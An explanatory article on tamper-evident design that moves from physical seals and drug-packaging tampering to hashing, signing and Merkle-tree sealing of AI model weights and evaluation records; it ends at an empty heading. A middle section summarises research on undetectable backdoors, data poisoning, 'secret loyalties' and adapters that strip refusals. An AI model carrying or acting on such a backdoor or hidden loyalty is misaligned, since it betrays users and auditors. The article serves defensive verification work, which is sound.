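# Tamper-evident and tamper-resistant design for AI model weights and audit logs

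## What seals and locks do, and what stands in for them in computing

Tamper-evident design means building a thing so that interference leaves a sign. The most familiar example is probably the safety button, the small raised circle in the middle of the metal lid on a jar of salsa or baby food. *Closures for Glass Containers* (2021), a guide from the US government's food inspection service (USDA FSIS), explains how the button works. A capping machine blows steam across the top of the filled jar to drive out the air, then puts the lid on. The trapped steam condenses and leaves a partial vacuum, and the air outside presses the button down. When the vacuum is lost, the button pops up.

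On the most common type of lid, the vacuum and some small metal lugs hold the cap on the glass, and they would hold it just as well without the button. Anybody can still open the jar in the shop. *Tamper Evident* (Smith, 2023), a history of the lid, describes Canadian shoppers in the 1960s who opened baby food on the shelf, tried a little and put it back. The pop-up lid reached baby food around 1963. It couldn't prevent this, but the raised button gave the next customer a reason to pick a different jar.

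A lock makes entry slow, noisy or dependent on a key, but a skilled burglar may leave it looking untouched. Seals record that unauthorized access took place, and "are not meant to resist or delay" it (Johnston, 2005, *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*). Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory has found a way round every seal it has studied. Some devices on cargo containers are both lock and seal. Johnston calls these barrier seals and considers them a compromise, neither the best seal for a given job nor the best lock.

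### Evident, resistant, responsive

Computer engineers took over the distinction and added a third kind of design. Their terms, following Weingart, in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a survey published in 2000, are these:

- **Tamper-resistant** design makes interference difficult, slow or costly. Weingart's comparison is a bank vault.
- **Tamper-responsive** design senses interference and reacts at once, like a burglar alarm. Where no guard is near enough to hear an alarm, the device may erase its own secret data instead.
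- **Tamper-evident** design leaves a sign that an inspector can find later. One of Weingart's examples is white paint that bleeds red when somebody cuts or scratches it.

A product can have any of these properties without the others. The jar lid is only tamper-evident. A plain padlock is only tamper-resistant, because a thief who picks it and snaps it shut again leaves nothing for the owner to notice. A motion alarm in a shop with an unlocked door is only responsive. It sounds a siren when somebody walks in, but it doesn't keep anyone out, and once somebody resets it, there is no visible sign of the entry. Resistance would sometimes even do harm. The thin plastic seal on an emergency handle has to break easily so that people can pull the handle, and the broken seal shows the maintenance crew afterwards that someone did.

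Weingart notes that the owner of a system that is only tamper-resistant may not learn of a break-in until much later, and may never learn of it if the attacker was neat and replaced the material removed. A tamper-evident system fails if nobody inspects it, so it needs a schedule of inspections and people who follow it.

It also needs a sign that lasts. An ordinary safety button shows whether the jar has a vacuum now, not whether it has had one ever since it left the factory. Resealing the jar and restoring the vacuum pulls the button back down. According to Smith, the lid maker Continental White Cap worked on this weakness in patents of the early 1990s, with a stiffer button that was harder to pull down a second time and with microcapsules that discolored the lid after opening. *Tamper Evidence* (Smith, 2011; a different Smith), in an encyclopedia of cryptography, includes the same condition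 in its formal definition, which says that tampering should cause an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe.

The sign also needs interpreting, because a raised button may mean either that someone opened the jar in the store or that the factory sealed it badly. Food inspectors value the button partly because it reveals jars that never had a proper vacuum.

Weingart describes the benefit of putting a tamper-evident layer over a tamper-resistant one. If the inner layer takes an attacker several days to get through, a regular audit may find the marks on the outer layer before the attacker has finished. For this to work, the interval between inspections has to be shorter than the time a break-in takes. If a vault takes three days to drill and is inspected only monthly, combining the two layers adds little.

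No combination makes a product "tamper-proof", though the word is common on packaging and in brochures. According to the encyclopedia entry, engineers treat it as an aspiration at most. Johnston objects that the word implies invincibility, which nobody could prove, and that a seal nobody can tamper with could not leave evidence of tampering. Johnston also dislikes calling seals "tamper-resistant", since resisting is what locks do. The confusion dates back to at least the late 1950s, when the glassmaker Owens-Illinois patented a lid for baby-food jars as a "tamper resistant closure".

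### Three claims about an AI system

A trained AI model is stored as a set of files containing numbers, called weights, which the computer calculates with whenever the model answers. A company that develops or runs a model also keeps other files, including reports of safety tests and logs of what the system has done. People outside the company have reasons to ask whether anybody has tampered with any of these files. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need reliable ways to verify the safeguards that AI developers promise. They also think outsiders are right to be skeptical when companies check their own work, given how that has gone in other industries.

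Three claims matter here.

1. **The deployed weights are the tested weights.** A developer would want to prove this to a hospital or bank that bought the system on the strength of its test results, and to a regulator who relied on the same results. Honest updates make the claim hard to keep true. AI systems change constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.
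2. **The evaluation records are unchanged.** An evaluation record is the stored account of a test: which model, which tasks, which settings, what results. The developer might have to prove its integrity to an investor or a regulator, and so might an outside testing firm whose client didn't like the findings. At present the public can rarely tell under what precise conditions a company ran an evaluation, or whether it softened or withheld bad news. This claim covers softening that happens after the record exists.
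3. **The safety logs are complete and unedited.** An audit log is a running record of events, kept so that someone can check later what happened. After an accident, the company operating the system would want to prove this claim to investigators, to its insurer and perhaps to a court; on an ordinary day, the engineers might have to prove it to their own board. The claim has two halves. If someone deletes one entry and touches nothing else, every remaining entry is authentic and the log is still incomplete.

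"Tampering" is a slightly awkward word for some of this. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *tampering* as an intentional but unauthorized act that modifies a system, its behavior or its data. A developer who replaces the tested weights with a newer version has authorized the change, so by that definition nobody has tampered with anything. The first claim is still false, though, and the hospital needs to know whether the weights have changed, regardless of who changed them or why.

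Cryptographers call the party making a claim about its system the **prover** and the party checking the claim the **verifier**. For the developer's three claims, the developer is the prover, and the regulator, customer, insurer or auditor is the verifier.

In the supermarket, the food company fits the lid, the shopper inspects it, and the suspect is a third person. An AI developer stores the weights, records and logs itself, and the verifier is partly checking the developer's own honesty, though thieves and careless employees are suspects too. A seal that the developer can quietly replace is therefore worth very little to the verifier. At the highest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company they audit, but they judge that level not yet feasible, either technically or organizationally.

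### Hashes, signatures and commitments

The nearest thing to a seal for a digital file is a **hash**, a short fixed-length value that a standard procedure computes from the data. People often compare it to a fingerprint. The University of Rhode Island's teaching material has a worked example that uses SHA-256, a widely used hash procedure. University of Rhode Island instructors took a sentence about Sally and some oranges and changed the full stop at the end to an exclamation mark. These are the two hashes, in the usual notation of digits and the letters a to f:

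| Sentence | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| Sally bought some oranges. | c7d5d423900d447a14790b23c51b03f1 daceaaf0dc0748332ad4ff4010e11576 |
| Sally bought some oranges! | 54adc935c48d8bd63a1ce14e1be32746 c720f9efc86b6f825e1d4fcbf41ab12e |

(The space in the middle is just to fit the page.) The two 64-character hashes match in two positions. Two random strings of this kind would match in about four, so you can't tell from the hashes how similar the sentences were.

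NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the official specification, shows where this sensitivity comes from. SHA-256 pads the data and cuts it into 512-bit blocks. It starts from a fixed value and mixes in each block in turn, producing a new value each time. The last value gives the hash. Each step uses the result of the step before, so a change in an early block carries through every later step. The output is always 256 bits long, whether the input is one sentence or a file of a million terabytes.

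There are far more possible files than possible hashes, so some different files must share a hash. The protection comes from the difficulty of finding them. Under NIST's standard, a hash procedure is secure if it is computationally infeasible to find either a message that matches a given hash or two different messages with the same hash. Researchers broke SHA-1, an older procedure in the same standard, in 2017. Once a procedure is broken, a matching hash is no longer reliable evidence that a file is unchanged. The CS 161 textbook chapter *Cryptographic Hashes* lists SHA-1 and the still older MD5 as insecure against attackers, and SHA-2 (the family that includes SHA-256) and SHA-3 as the two common families that experts believe to be secure.

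Even if a hash function is sound, anyone who alters a file can also compute the new hash and replace the old one, because the procedure is public and needs no key. The verifier therefore needs either a copy of the original hash that the suspect couldn't reach or a way to know who issued the hash.

A **digital signature** supplies the second of these. Its old equivalent is the signet ring pressed into hot wax. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing. To sign a file, the signer typically hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits both the file and the signer. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international standard for cryptographic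 equipment, says that a signature lets the recipient "prove the origin and integrity" of the data and protects against forgery, including forgery by the recipient.

However, the owner of a signet ring can always melt the wax and press the seal again. Similarly, a developer's signature on its own weights shows a customer that the file came from the developer and that no outsider altered it on the way, but the developer can still sign a different file later.

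To keep the prover from changing its own data unnoticed, the verifier can ask for a **commitment**. This is a value, usually a hash, that the prover publishes to fix the data without revealing them. Suppose a company finishes a safety evaluation in March and wants to keep the details confidential until June. It publishes a hash of the record in March and the record itself in June, when anyone can hash the record and compare. The company can't take back the hash it published, so if it has changed even a single result, the hashes won't match. If the data are easy to guess, the company also needs to add a long random string to the record before hashing, and reveal the string with the record in June. Otherwise, if the whole record were the word "pass" or "fail", an outsider could hash both words and see which one matched.

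### What each seal reacts to

Seals come in many materials. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, list brittle films, adhesive tapes, crimped cables, special containers, and electronic systems that watch continuously for a break in a wire or a bundle of optical fibers. Set beside their digital counterparts, they look like this:

| Seal | What it reacts to |
|---|---|
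| Safety button on a jar | Loss of the vacuum, from any cause |
| Adhesive tape or brittle film | Peeling, tearing or cracking |
| Paint that bleeds | A cut or scratch in the surface |
| Electronic seal with a fiber loop | A break in the fiber |
| Hash | A change to any bit of the data |
| Digital signature | A change to any bit of the data, or the wrong private key |
| Commitment | Any difference between the data fixed earlier and the data revealed later |

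Most physical seals, like those in the table, react when somebody crosses a boundary. Unscrewing the lid of a salsa jar pops the button, even if the shopper only looks inside and screws the lid back on. The paper in some bank checks is an exception, since it stains when a forger tries to wash off the ink but not when somebody reads the check. A hash depends only on a file's contents, so somebody can open the file, read all of it and close it without changing the hash.

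## How well physical seals work

Johnston's team at Los Alamos spent more than a decade opening seals and closing them again to measure how hard it is to leave no sign of tampering.

### The Los Alamos tests

Johnston and Garcia define *defeating* a seal narrowly, as reaching whatever it protects without leaving evidence that the seal's inspection procedure would detect. Cutting the seal off and walking away doesn't count, because the next inspector will see that it is gone. Whether an attack counts as a defeat therefore depends partly on the inspection, since the same repaired seal might pass a glance at a loading dock but fail under a microscope.

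The 1996 study covered 94 designs, most of them in widespread use. They included 28 adhesive tapes and 18 metal cables, along with bolts, ribbons, wire loops and a few other types. Only three designs were electronic. The team demonstrated between one and three defeats for each design. The quickest defeat took three seconds and the slowest about two hours. One person could easily carry the tools for any defeat, sometimes in a trouser pocket.

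By 2006, Johnston, Warner and colleagues had studied 244 seal designs closely, and they published the results in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that 46 of those designs were in use somewhere to safeguard nuclear material. All times below are for a well-practiced person working alone.

| | 1996 study | 2006 report |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | 94 | 244 |
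| Successful attacks | 132 | 393 |
| Attacks behind the averages | All of them | Only the fastest on each design |
| Mean time | 4.3 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Median time | not given | 43 seconds |
| Mean cost of tools and supplies | $56 | $78 |
| Median cost of tools and supplies | not given | $5 |
| Correlation between price of seal and time to defeat it | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The shorter mean time in 2006 doesn't show that seals had become worse, since that average leaves out the slower attacks.

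The last row is probably the most useful for a buyer. A correlation of 1 would mean that defeat time rose linearly with price, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The most expensive seals cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, yet in the 2006 data each extra dollar added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the defeat time. Electronic seals weren't substantially better than mechanical ones. Johnston attributes this to their having more parts to attack, and to inspectors trusting the electronic reading even when the seal has obvious physical damage.

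The tests provide less evidence of how often a real inspector would have been fooled. Johnston and Garcia write in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that sponsors rarely pay for blind trials, in which inspectors have to pick out the attacked seals without help. Most sponsors are content to watch a demonstration. Johnston and Garcia graded their own defeats by how closely an inspector would have to look to detect them. Defeats in the lowest grade would fool an inspector who follows the usual procedure, and those in the highest would survive state-of-the-art forensic analysis. Johnston and Garcia put about 15% of 289 defeats in the highest grade because they knew of no method that would reveal them. For the rest, they knew of some inspection that would work, though not necessarily one that anybody would carry out in the field.

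The 2006 report gives simple and inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of the attacks. Some involve a small change to the seal, but more of them change how people install and inspect it. Another 27% of the attacks have countermeasures that are feasible but harder or more expensive. However, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, found that users almost never make even the simple changes. Johnston and Garcia describe security managers who are distressed to see a seal defeated, relax when they hear that a cheap fix exists, and then never put it in place.

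### Poisoned medicine

Drug packaging is a harsher test of seals because shoppers have to spot the tampering, and some attackers have been murderers. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. The manufacturer recalled all Tylenol products nationwide, worth about $100 million. Some protective packaging already existed, but there was no federal standard, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020). The Tylenol packs met every requirement of the time, but nobody had designed them to show tampering.

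The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its first rule on medicine tampering on November 5, 1982, about five weeks after the Chicago Tylenol deaths. It required most medicines sold without a prescription to have an indicator or barrier that would visibly show the buyer if somebody had broken or removed it. The rule called this "tamper-resistant" packaging, although it described tamper-evident packaging.

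*Testing of Tamper-Resistant Packaging* (Sneden, 1983) suggests that buyers would struggle to spot tampering. Sneden showed consumers eleven kinds of package, some untouched and some opened and repaired. They misjudged the repaired packages 75% of the time and the untouched ones 30% of the time. If all the mistakes about untouched packages were false alarms, consumers suspected untouched packages slightly more often (30%) than repaired ones (25%).

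Three more people died from contaminated non-prescription drugs in 1986. All the known deaths of this kind involved two-piece hard gelatin capsules, so in 1989 the FDA required a second protective feature on their packages unless the capsules themselves were sealed.

In February 1991, three people in Washington State collapsed after taking the cold remedy Sudafed, and two of them died. *Cyanide Poisonings Associated with Over-the-Counter Medication* (1991), a report by CDC, the US public health agency, lists the product's four protections: a band around each capsule, a foil-backed blister pack, a box with a safety tab, and matching code numbers on the box and blister pack. Investigators had found four poisoned packages by then. Three had damage to the physical features, and in all four the numbers didn't match. FDA's proposed rule, *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter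 Human Drug Products* (1994), adds that the poisoned capsules were larger than real ones, lacked the company logo, the "Sudafed" imprint and the blue band, and contained a yellowish powder instead of white granules. The first victim survived. Her doctor compared the code numbers, but only after she had collapsed and the doctor began to suspect poison.

A seal may also fail to deter someone who doesn't mind the tampering being discovered. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that prosecutors had charged an insurance salesman with planting the poisoned packages in shops to disguise an attempt to murder his wife. If the prosecutors were right, his plan relied on people eventually discovering the tampering.

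The Sudafed packaging had met the FDA's standard and shown plenty of signs of tampering, so the agency focused on the buyer. Its final rule, *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998), required a seal on every two-piece capsule and replaced the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident". The FDA reasoned that the old term emphasized the packaging technology and could imply that the package was hard to breach. The new term was meant to tell buyers that the packaging would protect them only if they looked at it.

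One member of the public objected that this shifted the burden from the drug industry to "unsuspecting sick and poor consumers". The FDA replied that nobody can make a tamper-proof package, so any scheme depends partly on the buyer's attention. Another asked for packages that resisted tampering. The FDA thought this impractical because elderly and disabled people would have trouble opening them.

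The agency is right that signs of tampering only help if someone notices them, but the objection has some force, because shoppers are so bad at noticing. For *An Evaluation of Tamper-Resistant Packaging*, Iwaszkiewicz (1991) handed packages to shoppers one at a time and asked whether anybody had tampered with them. Of the 48 people who saw a tampered blister pack, one noticed. The jar-style safety button did best. Nineteen of 48 people misjudged the tampered lid before opening it and eight did afterwards, perhaps because they could press the button and listen for the vacuum as well as look. Iwaszkiewicz warns against using these figures to rank the technologies, since a different way of tampering would produce different results. In 1994 the FDA suggested a performance standard based on this kind of test, which would measure how likely a buyer was to spot the signs within a set time. It dropped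 the idea in 1998, saying that it preferred to leave manufacturers free to innovate.

Experts may be no better than shoppers at detecting tampering. The Los Alamos team has reopened many kinds of consumer packaging, including pop-up lids, without leaving obvious permanent evidence, and undergraduates usually do the work. At a 2006 conference on seals, a team member tampered with nine of 30 food and drug products. *Security Printing and Seals*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook, reports that 71 tamper-detection experts (Johnston says 72) each had to pick the three tampered products out of ten. They did no better than chance, even though they knew some products had been tampered with and most of them took much longer than the allotted four seconds per product.

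### A seal with nothing to hide

Johnston thinks conventional seals share a design flaw. They often detect an entry well enough, but must then store the evidence until an inspector arrives, which may be weeks later. Before then, the intruder can hide or erase the evidence, or fit a fresh seal.

His team's alternative is the **anti-evidence seal**. It starts out holding a secret which shows that nothing has happened yet, and it destroys the secret when somebody opens the container. One prototype, the Time Trap, is a small battery-powered device with a display, which sits inside the container. It works like this:

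1. The sender switches the seal on. The seal picks a secret number, the key, from 1 to 65,535. The sender keeps a copy and closes the container.
2. Every minute, the seal uses the key and the time to compute a new two-letter code, which is a very short hash. The display stays blank.
3. When the container opens, a light sensor reacts. The seal erases the key within a few microseconds. The display then permanently shows the time of opening and the code for that minute.
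4. The inspector who opens the container at the other end reads the display. If it shows the present time, and the letters match the ones computed from the sender's copy of the key, nobody has been in before.

Suppose an intruder opens the container at 3:12 and the display shows "3:12 RF". The inspector arrives at 6:00, so the intruder needs a display that will show 6:00 with the correct letters for that time. A replica of the device wouldn't help, because the intruder doesn't know the letters and the key that would produce them no longer exists. The intruder can't work out the key from "RF" either, because around 400 different keys would produce those letters at 3:12. Each of the two letters has 13 possible values, so a guess has one chance in 169, or about 0.6%, of being right. That chance is rather high if a smuggler has many containers, but a longer code with four bytes of secret data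 would reduce it to one in 4.3 billion.

With an ordinary seal the intruder has to remove a mark, which is often easy. With the Time Trap the intruder has to restore a secret without ever having known it. (Some audit logs rely on a similar trick, erasing each key after use.)

The design also catches inspectors who claim to have done checks they skipped. Sailors called this "gundecking", and it's a real problem when a port has thousands of containers to check. If headquarters keeps the key and the inspector has to report the letters, the only practical way to get them is to open the container.

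The parts for a prototype of the Time Trap cost less than $8. Its light sensor works well only in a container that is dark or nearly dark inside. A failing battery also makes the seal erase its key, and the designers concede that no electronic seal can reliably tell battery failure from tampering. They rated the Time Trap's security as "high" but called their ratings speculation, because none of the prototypes was fully developed. The rating would be more convincing if it came from a different team that had tried to defeat the seal.

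### Four conditions for a working seal

A seal reveals tampering only if opening it leaves a mark that nobody can undo and nobody can counterfeit the seal itself. An inspector must also have a record of the original seal and check the seal against it.

A sign of tampering should also have few innocent causes. Anderson's example is the seal on a truck's speed limiter, which often breaks when somebody steam-cleans the engine. Drivers know that the police can't prosecute them on the evidence of a broken seal alone.

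If a seal has no unique identity, an intruder can throw it away and fit a new one. The lid on a jar of salsa has no such identity, so any intact lid of the same type would pass inspection. Johnston and Garcia say that a seal must have a unique "fingerprint", such as a serial number. Printed numbers are fairly easy to copy. Some seals use a bundle of optical fibers, and the inspector compares a photograph of the end of the bundle with one taken on the day of sealing.

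An identity is useful only to an inspector who knows what the original looked like, and Johnston reports that most inspectors don't have a genuine seal for comparison. When his team asked volunteers to pick out counterfeit impressions of clay seals, like those of ancient Mesopotamia, they were wrong nearly a third of the time. The counterfeits were 7.5% to 9.5% smaller on average, which is easy to miss unless the real one is alongside. In one of Iwaszkiewicz's tests, the foil under a tampered bottle's cap lacked the printed words "Safety Seal", and no shopper gave that as a reason for suspicion. The current US drug rule, in eCFR's *Tamper-evident packaging requirements for over-the-counter (OTC) human drug products*, deals with part of this problem. The package must carry a statement telling the buyer which features to look for, in a place where it will survive if somebody removes them. (As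 of August 2026, the rule still said "tamper-resistant" in one place.)

The records used to check a seal also need protection, because an intruder who can change them doesn't need to repair the seal. Johnston counts tampering with the recorded serial number or the inspection report among the main types of attack on seals.

Johnston concludes that a simple seal used with great care can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used badly. Software can compare two hashes without the lapses in attention that affect human inspectors, but someone still has to run the comparison and act on the result.

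According to Anderson, some of the hardest sealing jobs are those where the suspect applies the seal. A typical case is a company that fears the contractor making its products will make extra ones to sell on the side. An AI developer that seals its own files is in the contractor's position.

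## Sealing a file of model weights

A SHA-256 hash is much harder to counterfeit than any seal Johnston's team defeated. The remaining work is mostly organizational. Someone has to compute the hash of the tested model, store it where the developer can't alter it, and compare it with the hash of the deployed files.

### From many files to one hash

A developer could run all of a model's files through SHA-256 in one long pass. But SHA-256 works through data in strict order, so extra processors wouldn't speed it up, and anyone who wanted to check a small part would have to hash everything again. A **Merkle tree** solves both problems. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, a design for checking models as they load, use one to hash weights. Sealing a model with a Merkle tree goes like this:

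1. List the model's files and cut them into blocks of a fixed size.
2. Hash each block separately.
3. Join each neighboring pair of hashes and hash the result, which gives a row half as long. Repeat until only one hash is left. This is the **root**.
4. Sign the root together with the list of files.
5. Publish the root, or leave a copy with somebody outside the company. Such a copy is an **anchor**. Write the root into the evaluation record too.
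6. Before loading the model, recompute the root from the files on disk and compare it with the anchor.

A model with 70 billion weights, or parameters, at 2 bytes each fills 140 GB. Dividing it into 4 MB blocks gives 35,000 hashes in the bottom row of the tree. The next three rows have 17,500, 8,750 and 4,375 hashes. Because 4,375 is odd, the procedure adds a dummy entry before continuing, and after 16 rounds in total one hash remains. All the hashes in the tree take up a little over 2 MB.

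An auditor who has the root can check block 20,000 without the other 34,999 blocks. The developer sends the block and the neighboring hash at each level, which makes 16 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 512 bytes. The auditor hashes the block, joins the result to the neighboring hash and hashes the pair, then repeats this with the neighboring hash at each higher level until reaching the top. If the final hash equals the root, the block is genuine.

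A proof for one block is no evidence about the rest, though. If a tamperer has changed a single block, an auditor who checks 100 blocks at random will miss the change 99.7% of the time. Somebody has to hash all 140 GB to establish that the whole model is unchanged.

### Model signing in practice

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) advise developers to sign a model during training and users to check the signature every time they use it. In June the group published the format of the signature file. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain that one signature can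 cover the weights, the configuration files, the training datasets and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model works on.

The format is usually flatter than the tree above. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a signed list with one hash per file. Developers of extremely large models can hash portions of files, and a root hash for the whole collection is optional. A verifier recomputes the hashes and accepts the signature as valid only if they all match the list.

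By default the tool signs through Sigstore, a service that lets developers sign models without having to protect a signing key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, so a company that reads the log can find out if a rogue employee has signed a model in its name.

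Some companies now sign their models, but adoption is patchy. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, including a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which is close to the size in the example. IBM signs its Granite models. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* explains how to check versions up to 5.0 and beyond, but still describes signing as experimental. People can download all of these models. Customers who only send questions to a model over the internet can't check its signature this way, because they have no files to hash.

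When a model is signed also matters. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature on the Llama model can reveal only changes made after that point. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release, and recommends signing at both points. To support the claim that the deployed weights are the tested weights, the root in the evaluation record has to come from the files the testers ran.

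Hashing takes seconds or minutes, depending mainly on how much of it runs in parallel. Before the 1.0 release, Sigstore developers timed a single run on Falcon-7B, a 14 GB model. On a machine with 48 virtual processors, verification took 1.8 seconds when the software hashed 1 GB pieces in parallel, and 11.8 seconds with an alternative method. On a machine with two virtual processors, both methods took about two minutes. At the fastest rate, the 140 GB model would take roughly 20 seconds if the disks could supply data that quickly.

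Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing onto a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. Hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters had taken up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash procedure. The GPU was up to 269 times as fast. With SHA-256, for which ordinary processors have special instructions, the same GPU was between 1.1 and 30 times as fast. Even without a GPU, the check is quick enough for a company that starts its model a few times a day to run it every time. The delay is more of a burden for a company that keeps starting new copies to meet demand.

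### Why repeating the tests is no substitute

Repeating the original tests on the deployed model would be simpler, but matching scores wouldn't prove that the hospital had the same model. Tests cover a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and a tamperer can leave the model's behavior on ordinary inputs unchanged. For example, an attacker can add a **backdoor**, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker knows and the tester doesn't.

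Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to secretly sell applicants instructions for changing a few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

The first method works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Roughly, the company adds a signature checker to the model. If certain unimportant digits in an application form a valid digital signature on the rest, the model reverses its decision. Otherwise it behaves as before. Nobody can forge a signature without the private key, so a tester who can only submit applications has no feasible way to find one on which the altered and original models disagree. The proof assumes that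 secure digital signatures exist, as most online security already does. It doesn't cover a tester who can read the weights and might spot the signature checker.

Their second method defeats even a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but chooses the supposedly random numbers in a special way. To tell the result from an honestly trained model, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Depending on the version, the problem involves lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. But the proof covers only two simple designs, random Fourier features and neural networks with one hidden layer.

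In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness in the lattice version, where people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the company's own. Their alternative covers deeper networks, and even a detector with unlimited computing power would have at most a small advantage. It requires the first layer to be random and fixed, and the later layers can't stretch or shrink differences very much. Its effect is also narrower, making very different inputs produce almost the same output. They describe a 2024 extension of the original work to language models as far from practical.

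*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models closer to those in everyday use. The attacker plants a backdoor by editing the weights of an image classifier that someone else has already trained. On one standard set of images, the backdoor's trigger worked more than 93% of the time, while accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance. The mathematical guarantee again depends on a problem that researchers believe to be hard.

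Choudhary and colleagues prove that nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored model from a clean copy with random noise added to its weights. Their proof doesn't cover comparison with the original file, and anyone who has the original's hash can reject the backdoored version in seconds. This check works because it doesn't depend on whether a change looks suspicious.

Comparing hashes cannot reveal a backdoor that the developer planted during training, because the tested model already contains it. A matching root is evidence only that the model is the one the testers had.

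The answer depends partly on who could have planted the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels on poisoned training examples can't give a backdoor this kind of cryptographic protection. A defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used could rerun the attacker's training and recover the rule for the trigger. Those examples may be very hard to find, and the proof doesn't cover detecting that a backdoor exists. Still, a cryptographically protected backdoor requires other means, such as control over the randomness in training or direct access to the weights. The developer's own staff are best placed to have either.

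In their policy report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) are most worried about "secret loyalties", where a model works for an attacker's interests in many kinds of situations without needing a trigger. An attacker might train such a model separately and swap it for the real one. They consider hashes and signed checkpoints (versions saved during training) the most promising defense against such a swap. They think poisoned training data is the larger danger, and a hash of the finished weights does not protect against it. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

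Banerjee and Aarne give direct edits to the weights a lower priority because crude edits are easy to spot. Weights set to zero show up as zeros in the file, and added noise makes the model visibly worse. The image-classifier attack suggests that a careful edit can be much harder to find, so their argument for hashing checkpoints is probably stronger than their ranking of threats implies.

### What belongs under the seal

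Suppose the hospital has the root of the tested weight files and nothing else. Here is how it would fare with four common changes:

| Change | Root of the original weight files | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Developer rounds the weights from 16 bits to 4 | No longer matches | Usually similar, but not identical |
| Developer adds a file of adapter weights | Still matches | May change a great deal |
| Developer rewrites the system prompt | Still matches | May change a great deal |
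| Developer converts the files to another format | No longer matches | The same, if the numbers are the same |

Rounding the weights, or **quantization**, makes a model cheaper to run. It would shrink the 140 GB example to about 35 GB and change nearly every block. The Coalition for Secure AI treats the result as a new model that needs its own signature, ideally one that refers back to the original. That reference only records the developer's claim that the smaller model came from the original. An auditor with the original weights can get better evidence by repeating the rounding and comparing hashes, provided the procedure always gives the same output. Matching hashes still wouldn't show that the smaller model passes the safety tests, so someone would have to run them again.

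An **adapter** is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model without changing the original files. A developer could train an adapter to make the model stop refusing dangerous requests, and the root of the original weights would still match. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) argues that a check has to cover both the base model and the adapter, and link the two.

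The **system prompt** is text that the operator puts in front of every conversation, and it isn't part of the weights. If the operator of a medical assistant adds the sentence "Never suggest a second opinion", this changes the hospital's product without changing any of the weights.

Converting a model to another file format breaks the seal even if the weights are unchanged. One remedy is to hash the weights themselves, as Gan and Ghodsi do when they hash each layer in memory. However, some file formats can also hold executable code, which a hash of the weights alone would not detect. Google engineers list this as a route for attackers in a statement on the April 2025 release. It seems safer to hash the whole file and accept some false alarms.

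For "the same model" to mean the same behavior, the seal has to cover everything that affects an answer. This includes the weights, any adapters, the configuration, the tokenizer, the system prompt, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the software that runs the model. If the model can search documents or use other programs, the seal has to cover those too, although they may change by the hour. The OpenSSF format lets the developer choose which files to sign, so a valid signature may not cover the system prompt. Even with everything sealed, the model may answer the same question differently each time, because it usually picks its words partly at random.

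A seal this broad breaks often, and a hash can't distinguish a trivial change from a grave one. Correcting a typo in the system prompt changes the root, just as adding an instruction to hide side effects would. Measuring the size of a change wouldn't reliably show how serious it is either. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, notes that a large shift in the weights may barely affect the output, while a small shift in a sensitive direction may affect it a lot.

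If each component has its own branch, the tree can at least show which one changed. The hospital can see that the weights are unchanged and only the prompt is new, so it can ask to read the prompt or request new tests.

### After the check

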